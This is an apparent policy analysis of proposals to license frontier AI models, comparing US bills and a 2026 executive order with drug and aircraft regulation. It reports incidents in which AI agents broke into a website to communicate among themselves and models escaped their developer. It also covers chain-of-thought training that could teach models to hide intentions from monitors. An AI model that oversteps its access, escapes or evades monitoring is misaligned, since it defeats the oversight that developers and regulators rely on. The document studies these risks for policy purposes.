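Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In his news release, he presented it as a way to oversee the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues described the bill as a full licensing system for advanced models, in which developers would need approval before releasing one. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organizations would carry them out.

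The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and require each model to meet government safety standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The two proposals appear to differ in what happens when the government does nothing. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until it is approved, so a slow regulator delays safe models along with dangerous ones. The SAFE draft allows a release unless the Secretary blocks it, which means a slow regulator might let a dangerous model through. The SAFE draft also relies less on the developer's incentive to produce evidence, because government evaluators would gather much of it.

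Several of the SAFE draft's duties fall on the developer rather than on individual models. The sponsors' outline includes safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them. Together with the power to require human oversight, such limits could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators could not check compliance with these limits by testing one finished model.

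Schiff has also shown interest in monitoring the company as well as the model. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted Congress to require them.

Supporters of approval also care about who writes the standard, since a developer could easily pass a test it designed itself. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for binding standards set by the government and for independent evaluations both before a company deploys a model internally and before it releases one (ARI, 2026).

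Senators were then negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would have let the federal government block models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would both leave stronger state laws in place, but only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor.

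### How the government held back models in 2026

The US government restricted at least three new models in June 2026 without a licensing law. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order setting up national security vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the process, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

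Anthropic then released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both offline within days to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be available only to customers the administration approved. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes officials approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

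Anthropic was obeying a directive, while OpenAI was responding to a request. O'Brien wrote that the Commerce Department had "effectively banned" Anthropic's Mythos 5. The department's authority probably came from export controls, since the ban applied to foreign users and the department runs the main US controls on exports of commercial technology. Export controls are a poor substitute for product approval because they concern who gets a technology, not whether it is safe for Americans to use. OpenAI could have refused in principle, but it may not have felt free to after seeing a rival's models go offline.

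In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies and organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reposted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. That may be narrowly true, but a developer has not really released its model if it can sell only to customers the government chooses.

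These holds caused delay, the main drawback of a veto, but probably brought less of the benefit. A veto leads developers to produce good evidence when they know what will satisfy the regulator. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials may have explained their criteria to the companies privately, but outside researchers could not judge whether the tests were any good.

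One intervention may even have reduced testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable, but the request meant fewer experts could look for faults in the meantime.

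Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalizing the administration's approach. A statute could improve on that approach by requiring a published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal, which holders of aviation certificates already have.

### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines, and they doubt that it would transfer easily to frontier AI. They give four reasons: the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and many organizations share the work, which makes development hard to observe.

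The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI models keep changing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, so an accident with one version may be poor evidence about another. In 2026, officials apparently had no trouble identifying Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. They would find it harder to decide whether a customer who fine-tuned one of these models and gave it new tools had made a new product.

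A regulator could also require the customer to obtain approval. But part of the objection still holds, because companies that build on someone else's model often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly as its developer can.

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. AI regulators face deep uncertainty, because they may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm they have identified, or may not think of the harm at all. Developers look for unknown dangers by "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

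Events in 2026 support this objection. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. A tester might well have checked whether the agents could break into a website, but would have been less likely to check whether they would use it to talk among themselves. The uncertainty is smaller for some dangers. For example, testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, the ability that led the government to intervene in June.

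A company can shelve a drug that fails its trials with little danger that anyone will steal and use it, but a thief can copy a rejected AI model, or another developer can build something similar. A model can also do harm outside the company before anyone applies to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off dangerous models. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

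The most serious objection to approving models only at release is that a model could cause harm before then. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a developer should also need approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or to operate a data center that trains and stores regulated models. The SAFE draft partly addresses this by requiring tests before internal deployment, but a model could still escape during training or the tests themselves.

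AI development is harder to observe than drug development. A drug company can hardly hide a large clinical trial, because it has to register the drug with the FDA, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. Insurers also make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug widely. An AI developer can train and test a model on its own computers, and it may not keep good records of what it finds. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners as of 2022.

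Finding out who is building frontier models is still fairly easy, because few companies can afford to and the owners of large data centers may notice the training runs. Seeing what happens inside those companies is much harder. OpenAI officials learned of the German incident weeks before it became public but kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report cited by Irwin. The gap between the break-in in May and the officials' discovery suggests the company did not know about it at first. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until someone at OpenAI noticed the break-in.

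### How approval could become workable

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are permanent. In their view, the hardest are enforcing the rules on testing and release and assessing catastrophic risk without established indicators. They suggest that governments learn from lighter rules first, as the US did with drugs. From 1906, the government could inspect ordinary drugs already on the market and remove them, but could not keep new ones off. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. In the meantime, scientists developed the pharmacology and statistics that made a veto useful.

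Registration and reporting rules for AI could play the same part by helping regulators learn which definitions of a "model" work in practice and which kinds of accident recur. Developers would need to report in a common format so that regulators could combine the data. Carpenter and Ezell warn that decades of experience with reports of drug side effects suggest this will take time and money.

Better tests would help too. Carpenter and Ezell mention giving red teams deeper access to models, examining the computations inside a model, and running it in more realistic settings. Drug regulators often accept a "surrogate endpoint", such as tumor shrinkage, because they can measure it sooner than survival. An AI regulator would similarly need a measurable ability or tendency that gives reliable warning of catastrophic harm. Researchers have some candidate measures for cyberattacks but fewer for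 a loss of human control.

Countries would also have to coordinate, since a developer could move to wherever the rules were weakest. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, because Europe once had looser rules than the United States but moved toward the stricter American approach. Carpenter and Ezell would still avoid making every country's rules identical too early, because regulators learn by comparing different rules.

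If regulators learn gradually, the worst accident could happen before they have learned enough. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this and accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. The SAFE draft tries to do both by including emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately and delaying most other measures by 18 months. That delay may be long for AI, but it leaves very little time to write good safety standards, since the FDA's system took most of a century to develop.

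## The case against requiring either license

Someone can believe that frontier models may cause harm and still oppose licensing. Opponents argue that permits would delay useful products and that regulators have no settled way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. They also fear that officials would use the power to refuse permits against companies they dislike.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out much of this case in June 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argued that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before the auditors finished. They also warned that each required sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to block progress, and that developers might move abroad. Finally, they argued that auditing an algorithm differs from auditing accounts because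 science cannot settle how much privacy or accuracy to give up for safety. This last argument applies better to a hiring tool than to a model that might help someone make a weapon, since nearly everyone agrees that a model should not give that help.

Thierer and Chilson also expected established companies to help write the rules and accept their cost, because the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. They saw no need for a new agency, since the risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music, and existing agencies know their fields. This argument is weaker against the bills of 2026, which concern a few developers and a few catastrophic risks that require specialists. Thierer also argued in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the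 same rules.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about the lack of settled tests. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that drug companies can rely on established science to decide which risks to look for and how to run a trial. But red-teaming methods are largely improvised and change with each generation of models, so governments have been unable to specify which tests to run or what results to accept. Licensing based on poor tests could block a harmless model or give official approval to a dangerous one.

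### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, tried to get government testing without licensing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order says that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

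Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, but companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump canceled the planned signing of an earlier version and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (PBS).

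Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Critics with very different politics called the result de facto licensing. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described a hypothetical in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before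 an election but deny it to the Democrats.

These events support the fear of political abuse, but they are weak evidence against a licensing statute, because there was none. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed for AI but concludes that informal review may be worse, because it lacks a statute's safeguards. Rejecting licenses also leaves the president with export controls and other powers that can serve the same purpose. An opponent of licensing who fears political abuse therefore needs a way to limit those powers as well.

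### What stricter drug approval cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of product approval comes from economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 drug amendments. Under the previous law, a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe and could sell it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The amendments required well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked and put human trials under FDA supervision.

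Drug applications became much longer. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different drugs, so the law may not account for the whole increase.

Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from growth in demand for drugs. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website critical of the FDA, the model matched the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient has not been sold before) a year afterwards. Companies introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

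To estimate the benefit of the law, Peltzman asked how much money doctors had been wasting on drugs that did not work. If false claims had misled them, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later, and found little difference even before 1962. Peltzman therefore estimated that having fewer ineffective drugs saved only about $100 million a year. The estimated losses were $300–400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information, and $50 million from weaker competition, which left a net cost of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman also tried to compare the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, with the harm from delaying major advances, but the comparison was highly speculative.

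FDA officials replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. But Peltzman's model already allowed for changes in demand, and he considered the FDA's judgments of importance subjective. A more serious weakness is that his method measures a drug's value by what doctors keep buying, so it counts a useless drug as useful if they go on prescribing it for four years. Senator Gaylord Nelson made this point at hearings in 1973, citing a drug that most experts thought doctors greatly overused. An economist working for a government review panel later concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment on the law's overall effect on consumers.

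The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by comparing individual drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He reviewed the medical evidence, surveyed doctors in both countries, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter system. In 1973 the FDA told Nelson's committee that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. The following year, the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs sold abroad offered modest gains. Seidman also reports that the agency approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, which several staff members blamed on one official who distrusted drug companies.

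But delay sometimes protected patients. Britain had a heart drug, practolol, that the United States lacked. It suited some patients who could not take the American alternative, but after it went on sale, British doctors found that it could seriously damage the eyes.

More recent evidence also favors speed in some cases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and that the gains to consumers from easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 outweighed the loss of innovation. These findings support faster regulation but don't show what would happen without a regulator.

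Peltzman's study is similarly limited as evidence about AI. It measured the cost of adding stricter rules to an existing safety review, so it cannot show that the review itself was a mistake. Much of the added burden came from proving that drugs worked, but the main AI proposals would not require developers to prove that a model is useful. The FDA's Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, and drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute (2024) believe that the 1962 amendments would not have done so. If they are right, Congress responded to a disaster with rules that would not have prevented it, and it could do the same after an AI accident.

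Regulators may also be too cautious because the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than the victims of delay. An FDA commissioner said in 1974 that the agency could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. The pressure on an AI regulator might be more balanced, because politicians also worry about falling behind China.

### Lighter rules for small aircraft

Aviation offers a more direct test of doing without both approvals, because the FAA regulates some aircraft less strictly than airliners. Dourado's *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* describes a "safety continuum". Airliners are at the strict end. Certifying a new one can cost billions of dollars, and the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Smaller aircraft under Part 23, with up to 19 passenger seats, still need type certificates, but in 2017 the FAA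 made the Part 23 rules less prescriptive and let manufacturers use standards agreed within the industry to show compliance.

Light-sport aircraft, a category the FAA created in 2004, need neither a type certificate nor a production certificate. The manufacturer declares that the aircraft meets an industry standard, so it can change a design or update its software without the slow approvals a certified aircraft needs. Until recently these aircraft could have only two seats and, in most cases, weigh no more than 1,320 pounds. The final rule of July 2025 removed the weight limit and allowed airplanes with four seats, according to DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025). In place of the weight limit, the rule sets a limit of up to 61 knots for stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up (AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here*).

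The FAA expects this loosening to save lives. Experimental aircraft, which amateurs build with no required standard to meet, have about twice as many fatal accidents per hour as light-sport aircraft in most years, and fly about six times as many hours. If a third of those experimental hours moved to light-sport aircraft and the accident rates stayed the same, fatal accidents across the two groups would fall by about 15 percent.

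The accident rates may change because the new aircraft can be heavier and faster. Some pilots may also switch to them from fully certified aircraft, which would reduce or reverse the gain. The new airworthiness requirements took effect only on July 24, 2026, according to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*, so it is too early to judge the effect from accident figures.

Dourado blames 70 years of overregulation for the stagnation of small aircraft, but also mentions the glut of surplus military planes after 1945 and the difficulty of learning to fly. The FAA relaxed certification for aircraft that carry few people but kept it for airliners. So even if certification was the main cause, opponents of AI licensing can cite this example more convincingly against licensing small models than against licensing a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.

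### Liability, disclosure and private regulators

Thierer and Chilson would rely on existing law, including lawsuits, consumer protection and the agencies that already oversee each industry. The history of small aircraft shows a danger in relying on lawsuits. Ball recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by the 1980s, aircraft makers were among the businesses that could not afford liability insurance, and sometimes could not get it at all.

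Ball would hold a developer liable if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people, but sees lawsuits as a poor remedy when customers misuse a model. People can use general intelligence for almost anything, so a court would struggle to say which misuses the developer should have foreseen. Juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arose. Lawsuits are also expensive. Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

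Disclosure demands less of developers than licensing. Thierer and Chilson doubt its value, because food labels and privacy notices have little effect on what consumers do. Hadfield wants developers to disclose to the government instead. They would register their most advanced models and confidentially report each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. They would not have to pass any test, but businesses could buy only registered models, and the government could suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger. That power would make registration much like a license that every developer gets automatically and can later lose.

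Both Hadfield and Ball also propose competing private regulators, which the government would license and supervise. The competition is meant to attract money and talent to the job of inventing better tests. The two plans differ in how much choice they leave the developer:

| | Hadfield | Ball's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Joining** | Compulsory, with a choice of regulator | Voluntary |
| **Standards** | The government sets the outcomes, and private regulators work out how to achieve them | Private regulators write the standards |
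| **Reason to comply** | Penalties for developers not in good standing with a regulator | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, except after reckless or deceitful conduct |

Hadfield's version comes close to licensing, because a developer could not operate lawfully without a private body's approval. Ball's version avoids a mandatory license, but a developer confident of winning in court could stay out of the scheme.

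A developer could choose the most lenient regulator, just as it could choose the most lenient verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Ball replies that careful companies would avoid lax regulators, because if the government revoked a negligent regulator's license, every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection. But there are only a few frontier developers, so officials might hesitate to revoke a license when several of them would lose protection at once.

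Supervising the private regulators would be hardest for the worst risks, because a government cannot wait for several biological attacks to learn which regulator's tests were inadequate. Comparing regulators' records works for harms a government can count, such as crashes by self-driving cars.

### Weighing delay against irreversible harm

Supporters of licensing reply that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting because a model in the wrong hands could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical but says the underlying abilities are real, especially in hacking. A company can recall a bad drug, though too late for some patients, but nobody can recall published model weights or be sure of containing an engineered disease.

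Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a model would speed up the discovery of a treatment, some patients will die while a regulator reviews it. A 30-day review would do far less harm than the years that drug trials can take, but the harm would grow if officials kept asking for more evidence.

Much of this dispute is about facts: how likely a catastrophe is, whether tests would detect the danger in time, how long reviews would last, and whether foreign developers would release similar models first. Experience could narrow some of these disagreements. For instance, regulators could record how often their tests miss an ability that users later discover. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe will be much harder to estimate.

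People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about licensing. Some would give up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a small chance of disaster, and others would not. They may also disagree about whether the developer should have to prove a model safe or the government should have to prove it dangerous, and whether to trust the company or the president with the final decision.

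## What counts as design, production and operation for an AI model

Both sides of the licensing debate draw on aviation and drug regulation, but an AI company has no obvious equivalent of a drawing office, factory or fleet. The permissions it would need depend on whether training a model and running it count as design, production or operation.

### Perfect copies leave little for a factory check

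A production certificate exists mainly because later aircraft can differ from the first, whereas copies of a model's weights are identical. An engineer can check a copy by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from everything in the file, with that of the approved version. If even one weight has changed, the checksums will almost certainly differ. This check takes little effort and would give a regulator the same assurance as a factory inspection.

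Every exact copy of a model's weights contains the same flaws, whereas a manufacturing fault in a drug may affect only one tablet in a thousand. Testers can learn about all the copies by examining one, but they can try only a tiny share of the tasks that people will give it.

Copies of a model with identical weights can still perform differently. Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run the model, none of which a checksum of the weights would have revealed.

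### Three readings of the comparison

If training counts as design, the finished weights are the blueprint and manufacturing is copying a file. Each model would need something like a type certificate, and nobody would need a production certificate. Whether the developer needed a license would depend on which aviation system lawmakers copied, since Europe approves design organizations and the United States does not.

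The weakness of this reading is that AI developers control and understand their designs less than aircraft designers do. An aircraft designer chooses the thickness of a wing and can calculate the load that will break it. AI developers choose the data, the structure of the network and the rewards, but the training process sets the weights. Nobody can yet read a model's full behavior from its weights, so the regulator would have to rely much more on tests than an aviation regulator does.

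If training counts as manufacture, the code, data and rewards are the design, and the training run is production. The closest comparison is with biologics, because living cells do not produce exactly the same medicine every time. Two training runs with the same recipe also usually produce different weights, since they normally start from random numbers. The developer would need a production certificate or something like GMP, and would decide after each run whether the result was fit for release. It would also have to check its data suppliers, as a drug company checks the makers of its ingredients.

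An incident at OpenAI shows what such rules might catch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Rewarding a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide those signs, so OpenAI had a policy against it. In May 2026 the company disclosed that some training runs had accidentally broken the policy, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models, which included GPT-5.4 Thinking, had become harder to monitor. Under a rule like GMP, a regulator could have acted on the faulty process without proving that it had damaged the models.

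Drug companies commonly make several successful batches at full scale to show that a process is under control, whereas a developer usually carries out its largest training run only once because of the cost. A regulator could check whether the developer followed its recipe and recorded any departures from it, but could not learn from a single run how much the results would vary if the developer repeated it.

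Hosting a model is similar to operating an airline. The host decides who may use the model, which filters to apply and how closely to watch for misuse, and it can change any of these in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and from "deployers", which offer models or applications to end users. It recommends that governments require all three to secure the systems they control.

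On this reading, the host needs an operator's license that lists the models it may run, much as an airline's operations specifications list its aircraft. A cloud company would need one to host another company's model, even if it had never trained a model. A developer that published a model's weights and hosted nothing would not need one. The comparison has an important limit, because an airline's own pilots fly its aircraft, while a host's customers decide what to ask of the model.

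These readings are compatible because they describe successive stages of the same work, and the largest developers do all of it. Together they suggest that licensing companies to copy models accurately would add little, and that approving how a company trains or hosts models would add more.

### One approved model and four changes

Suppose a regulator has approved a hosted model that answers questions in text, with filters that block requests for help with weapons. The company then makes four changes. It fine-tunes the model on legal documents to improve its legal answers. It compresses the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed for the weights by three quarters. It adds tools that let the model browse the web and run computer code. Finally, biologists complain that the filters block ordinary questions, so the company weakens them.

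No aviation or drug rule covers these changes, so the table gives the nearest equivalents. The last column applies the test for a "substantial modification" in the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Change | Aviation rules | Drug rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | Major, because it can alter how the model behaves | A new application if the weights are like a drug's molecule; probably advance approval if fine-tuning is like a manufacturing step | Unclear |
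| **Compression** | Minor if it has no appreciable effect on safety, otherwise major | Advance approval or a 30-day notice, depending on the risk | Probably not substantial |
| **New tools** | Major, and the operator may need new permission too | Approval for a new use | Substantial if the tools make a catastrophic risk assessment necessary |
| **Weaker filters** | Major if the filters are part of the design, otherwise a change to the operator's permissions | Advance approval for loosening a safety restriction | Substantial if the change is significant and makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary |

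The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing weights and adding a feature. A developer that fine-tunes its own model doesn't necessarily change how it deploys the model, so a literal reader might exclude this kind of fine-tuning. But the bill elsewhere mentions fine-tuning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters meant to include it. The Under Secretary's rules could settle the question.

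The definition is also somewhat circular. A change counts only if it calls for a risk assessment, but a developer may not know that a change is risky without assessing it. For example, fine-tuning on harmless documents can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

If a customer fine-tuned the model, the nearest aviation equivalent would be a supplemental type certificate held by the customer. Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product is hardest to solve in this case. The bill counts the computing used for both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a small firm that slightly adjusted a downloaded frontier model might become a "frontier developer" with reporting duties.

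Compressing a model resembles making a generic drug. The generic company does not normally repeat the original trials, but it has to show that the body absorbs its version at about the same rate and to the same extent as the original. An AI company could likewise agree in advance on the largest acceptable difference between the original and compressed models, then run both through the same tests. It would need to look at dangerous requests separately, because a good average score can hide a large change on rare tasks.

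Giving a model new tools doesn't change its weights, so a regulator that had approved only the weights would have no reason to review the model again. Yet a model that could only describe a cyberattack before might now be able to carry one out. Drug law offers a partial answer, since a company needs approval to market a drug for a new use, but doctors can generally prescribe it for unapproved uses. Customers who connect a model to their own tools are in a similar position to those doctors.

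**Weakening or removing a model's filters** changes the approved product only if the filters were a condition of approval. Regulators already attach such conditions to some drugs. In the United States, for example, patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests to get isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, and the manufacturers cannot drop that requirement without the FDA's agreement. An AI regulator could require filters in the same way.

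A model that refuses less often, can run code and has weaker filters may pose a combined risk that reviewers would miss if they looked at each change alone. The FAA must consider earlier relevant changes when it judges a new one. The bill's definition does not require developers to add up a series of small changes, though the Under Secretary could.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

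The FDA has tried to approve the producers of fast-changing software so that it could review their products less. In July 2017 it launched a pilot for software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) explains that the legal framework for devices dated from 1976 and did not suit products that companies update frequently.

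Nine organizations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more.

Under Pre-Cert, the FDA planned to appraise each company and then decide whether each of its products needed a review before sale. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, those reviews would be shorter, and the company would monitor all its products in use. Bradley Thompson, a medical device lawyer, likened the plan to a good manufacturing practice (GMP) regulation "on steroids" in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*. He thought the FDA wanted to know more about quality than product tests could show.

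FDA staff appraised some companies in person and others remotely. They looked at 12 areas, including leadership, risk management, control of changes and work done by outside suppliers. They met software engineers and staff from customer service and human resources. They also collected 250 possible measures of performance and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update and returns to the previous version. The FDA learned more from these measures than it would have from written procedures alone. The most mature companies could point to occasions when a measure had led them to improve a product.

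The FDA first tested precertification on applications it had already reviewed, replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. The agency then tried the method on new applications, using a "mock" file alongside the normal one so that the trial would not affect the real decision. The FDA found few suitable products and concluded that this was not the best way to test the idea.

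Information about a company's development process was useful for several of its products at once. But the FDA could not yet identify even a class of low-risk devices for which appraising the company would be enough. For moderate-risk devices in general, appraising the company could not replace reviewing the product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. Product reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk devices.

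This is evidence against licensing only the developer, since frontier models are new and some of their risks are severe. It supports using one appraisal of a company to shorten reviews of its products. But the pilot did not establish that well-run companies make safer software. The FDA assumed this, and the nine participants were a poor sample for testing it, since they were volunteers and several were famous companies. The early appraisals also had no preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

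The FDA decided that it could not run the program under existing law. It could not make participants supply information beyond what the statute already required, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. It had also limited the trial to the legal route for novel devices, where approving a device sets safety conditions for later devices of the same kind, whoever makes them. A shorter review designed for a company with a good appraisal would therefore have set the terms for competitors that the FDA had never appraised. The agency asked for new legislation to supplement the existing routes. A government that wanted to give licensed AI developers lighter model reviews would probably need new legislation too.

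### Approving software changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the precertification pilot's final report, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices, but it did not create a precertification program. In such a plan, a company describes changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without another application. The agency had accepted an early plan in 2020 for Caption Guidance, AI software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

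Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, a plan for changing an AI device should have three parts. For software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, the company would first describe the change, such as retraining the software to work with another brand of scanner. It would then set out a protocol covering how it will collect new scans, which scans it will keep out of training for testing, how many strokes the new version must detect, and how it will inform users. Finally, it would assess the benefits and risks of the change, including its effect in combination with other planned changes.

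If the retrained software misses too many strokes, the company cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot use the plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would be a new purpose. Drug companies use similar protocols to get manufacturing changes approved in advance.

These plans weaken the argument that regulators must choose between approving the company and reviewing every update to its product. They would probably suit the compressed model above, since the developer could specify the tests and the largest acceptable drop in performance. They might suit the legal fine-tuning too, if the developer also retested the model's refusals. They would suit new tools less well. Stroke software has one job and a measurable error rate, but neither the developer nor the regulator could list everything a general-purpose model might do with a web browser.

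### Internal deployment and experimental permits

Aviation and drug regulators oversee products before final approval. The FAA issues experimental airworthiness certificates for aircraft that are still being tested. These aircraft may not carry paying passengers, may fly only for approved purposes, and normally have to stay away from crowded areas until the FAA allows otherwise. The FDA can stop a drug trial, and during the trial the company has 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

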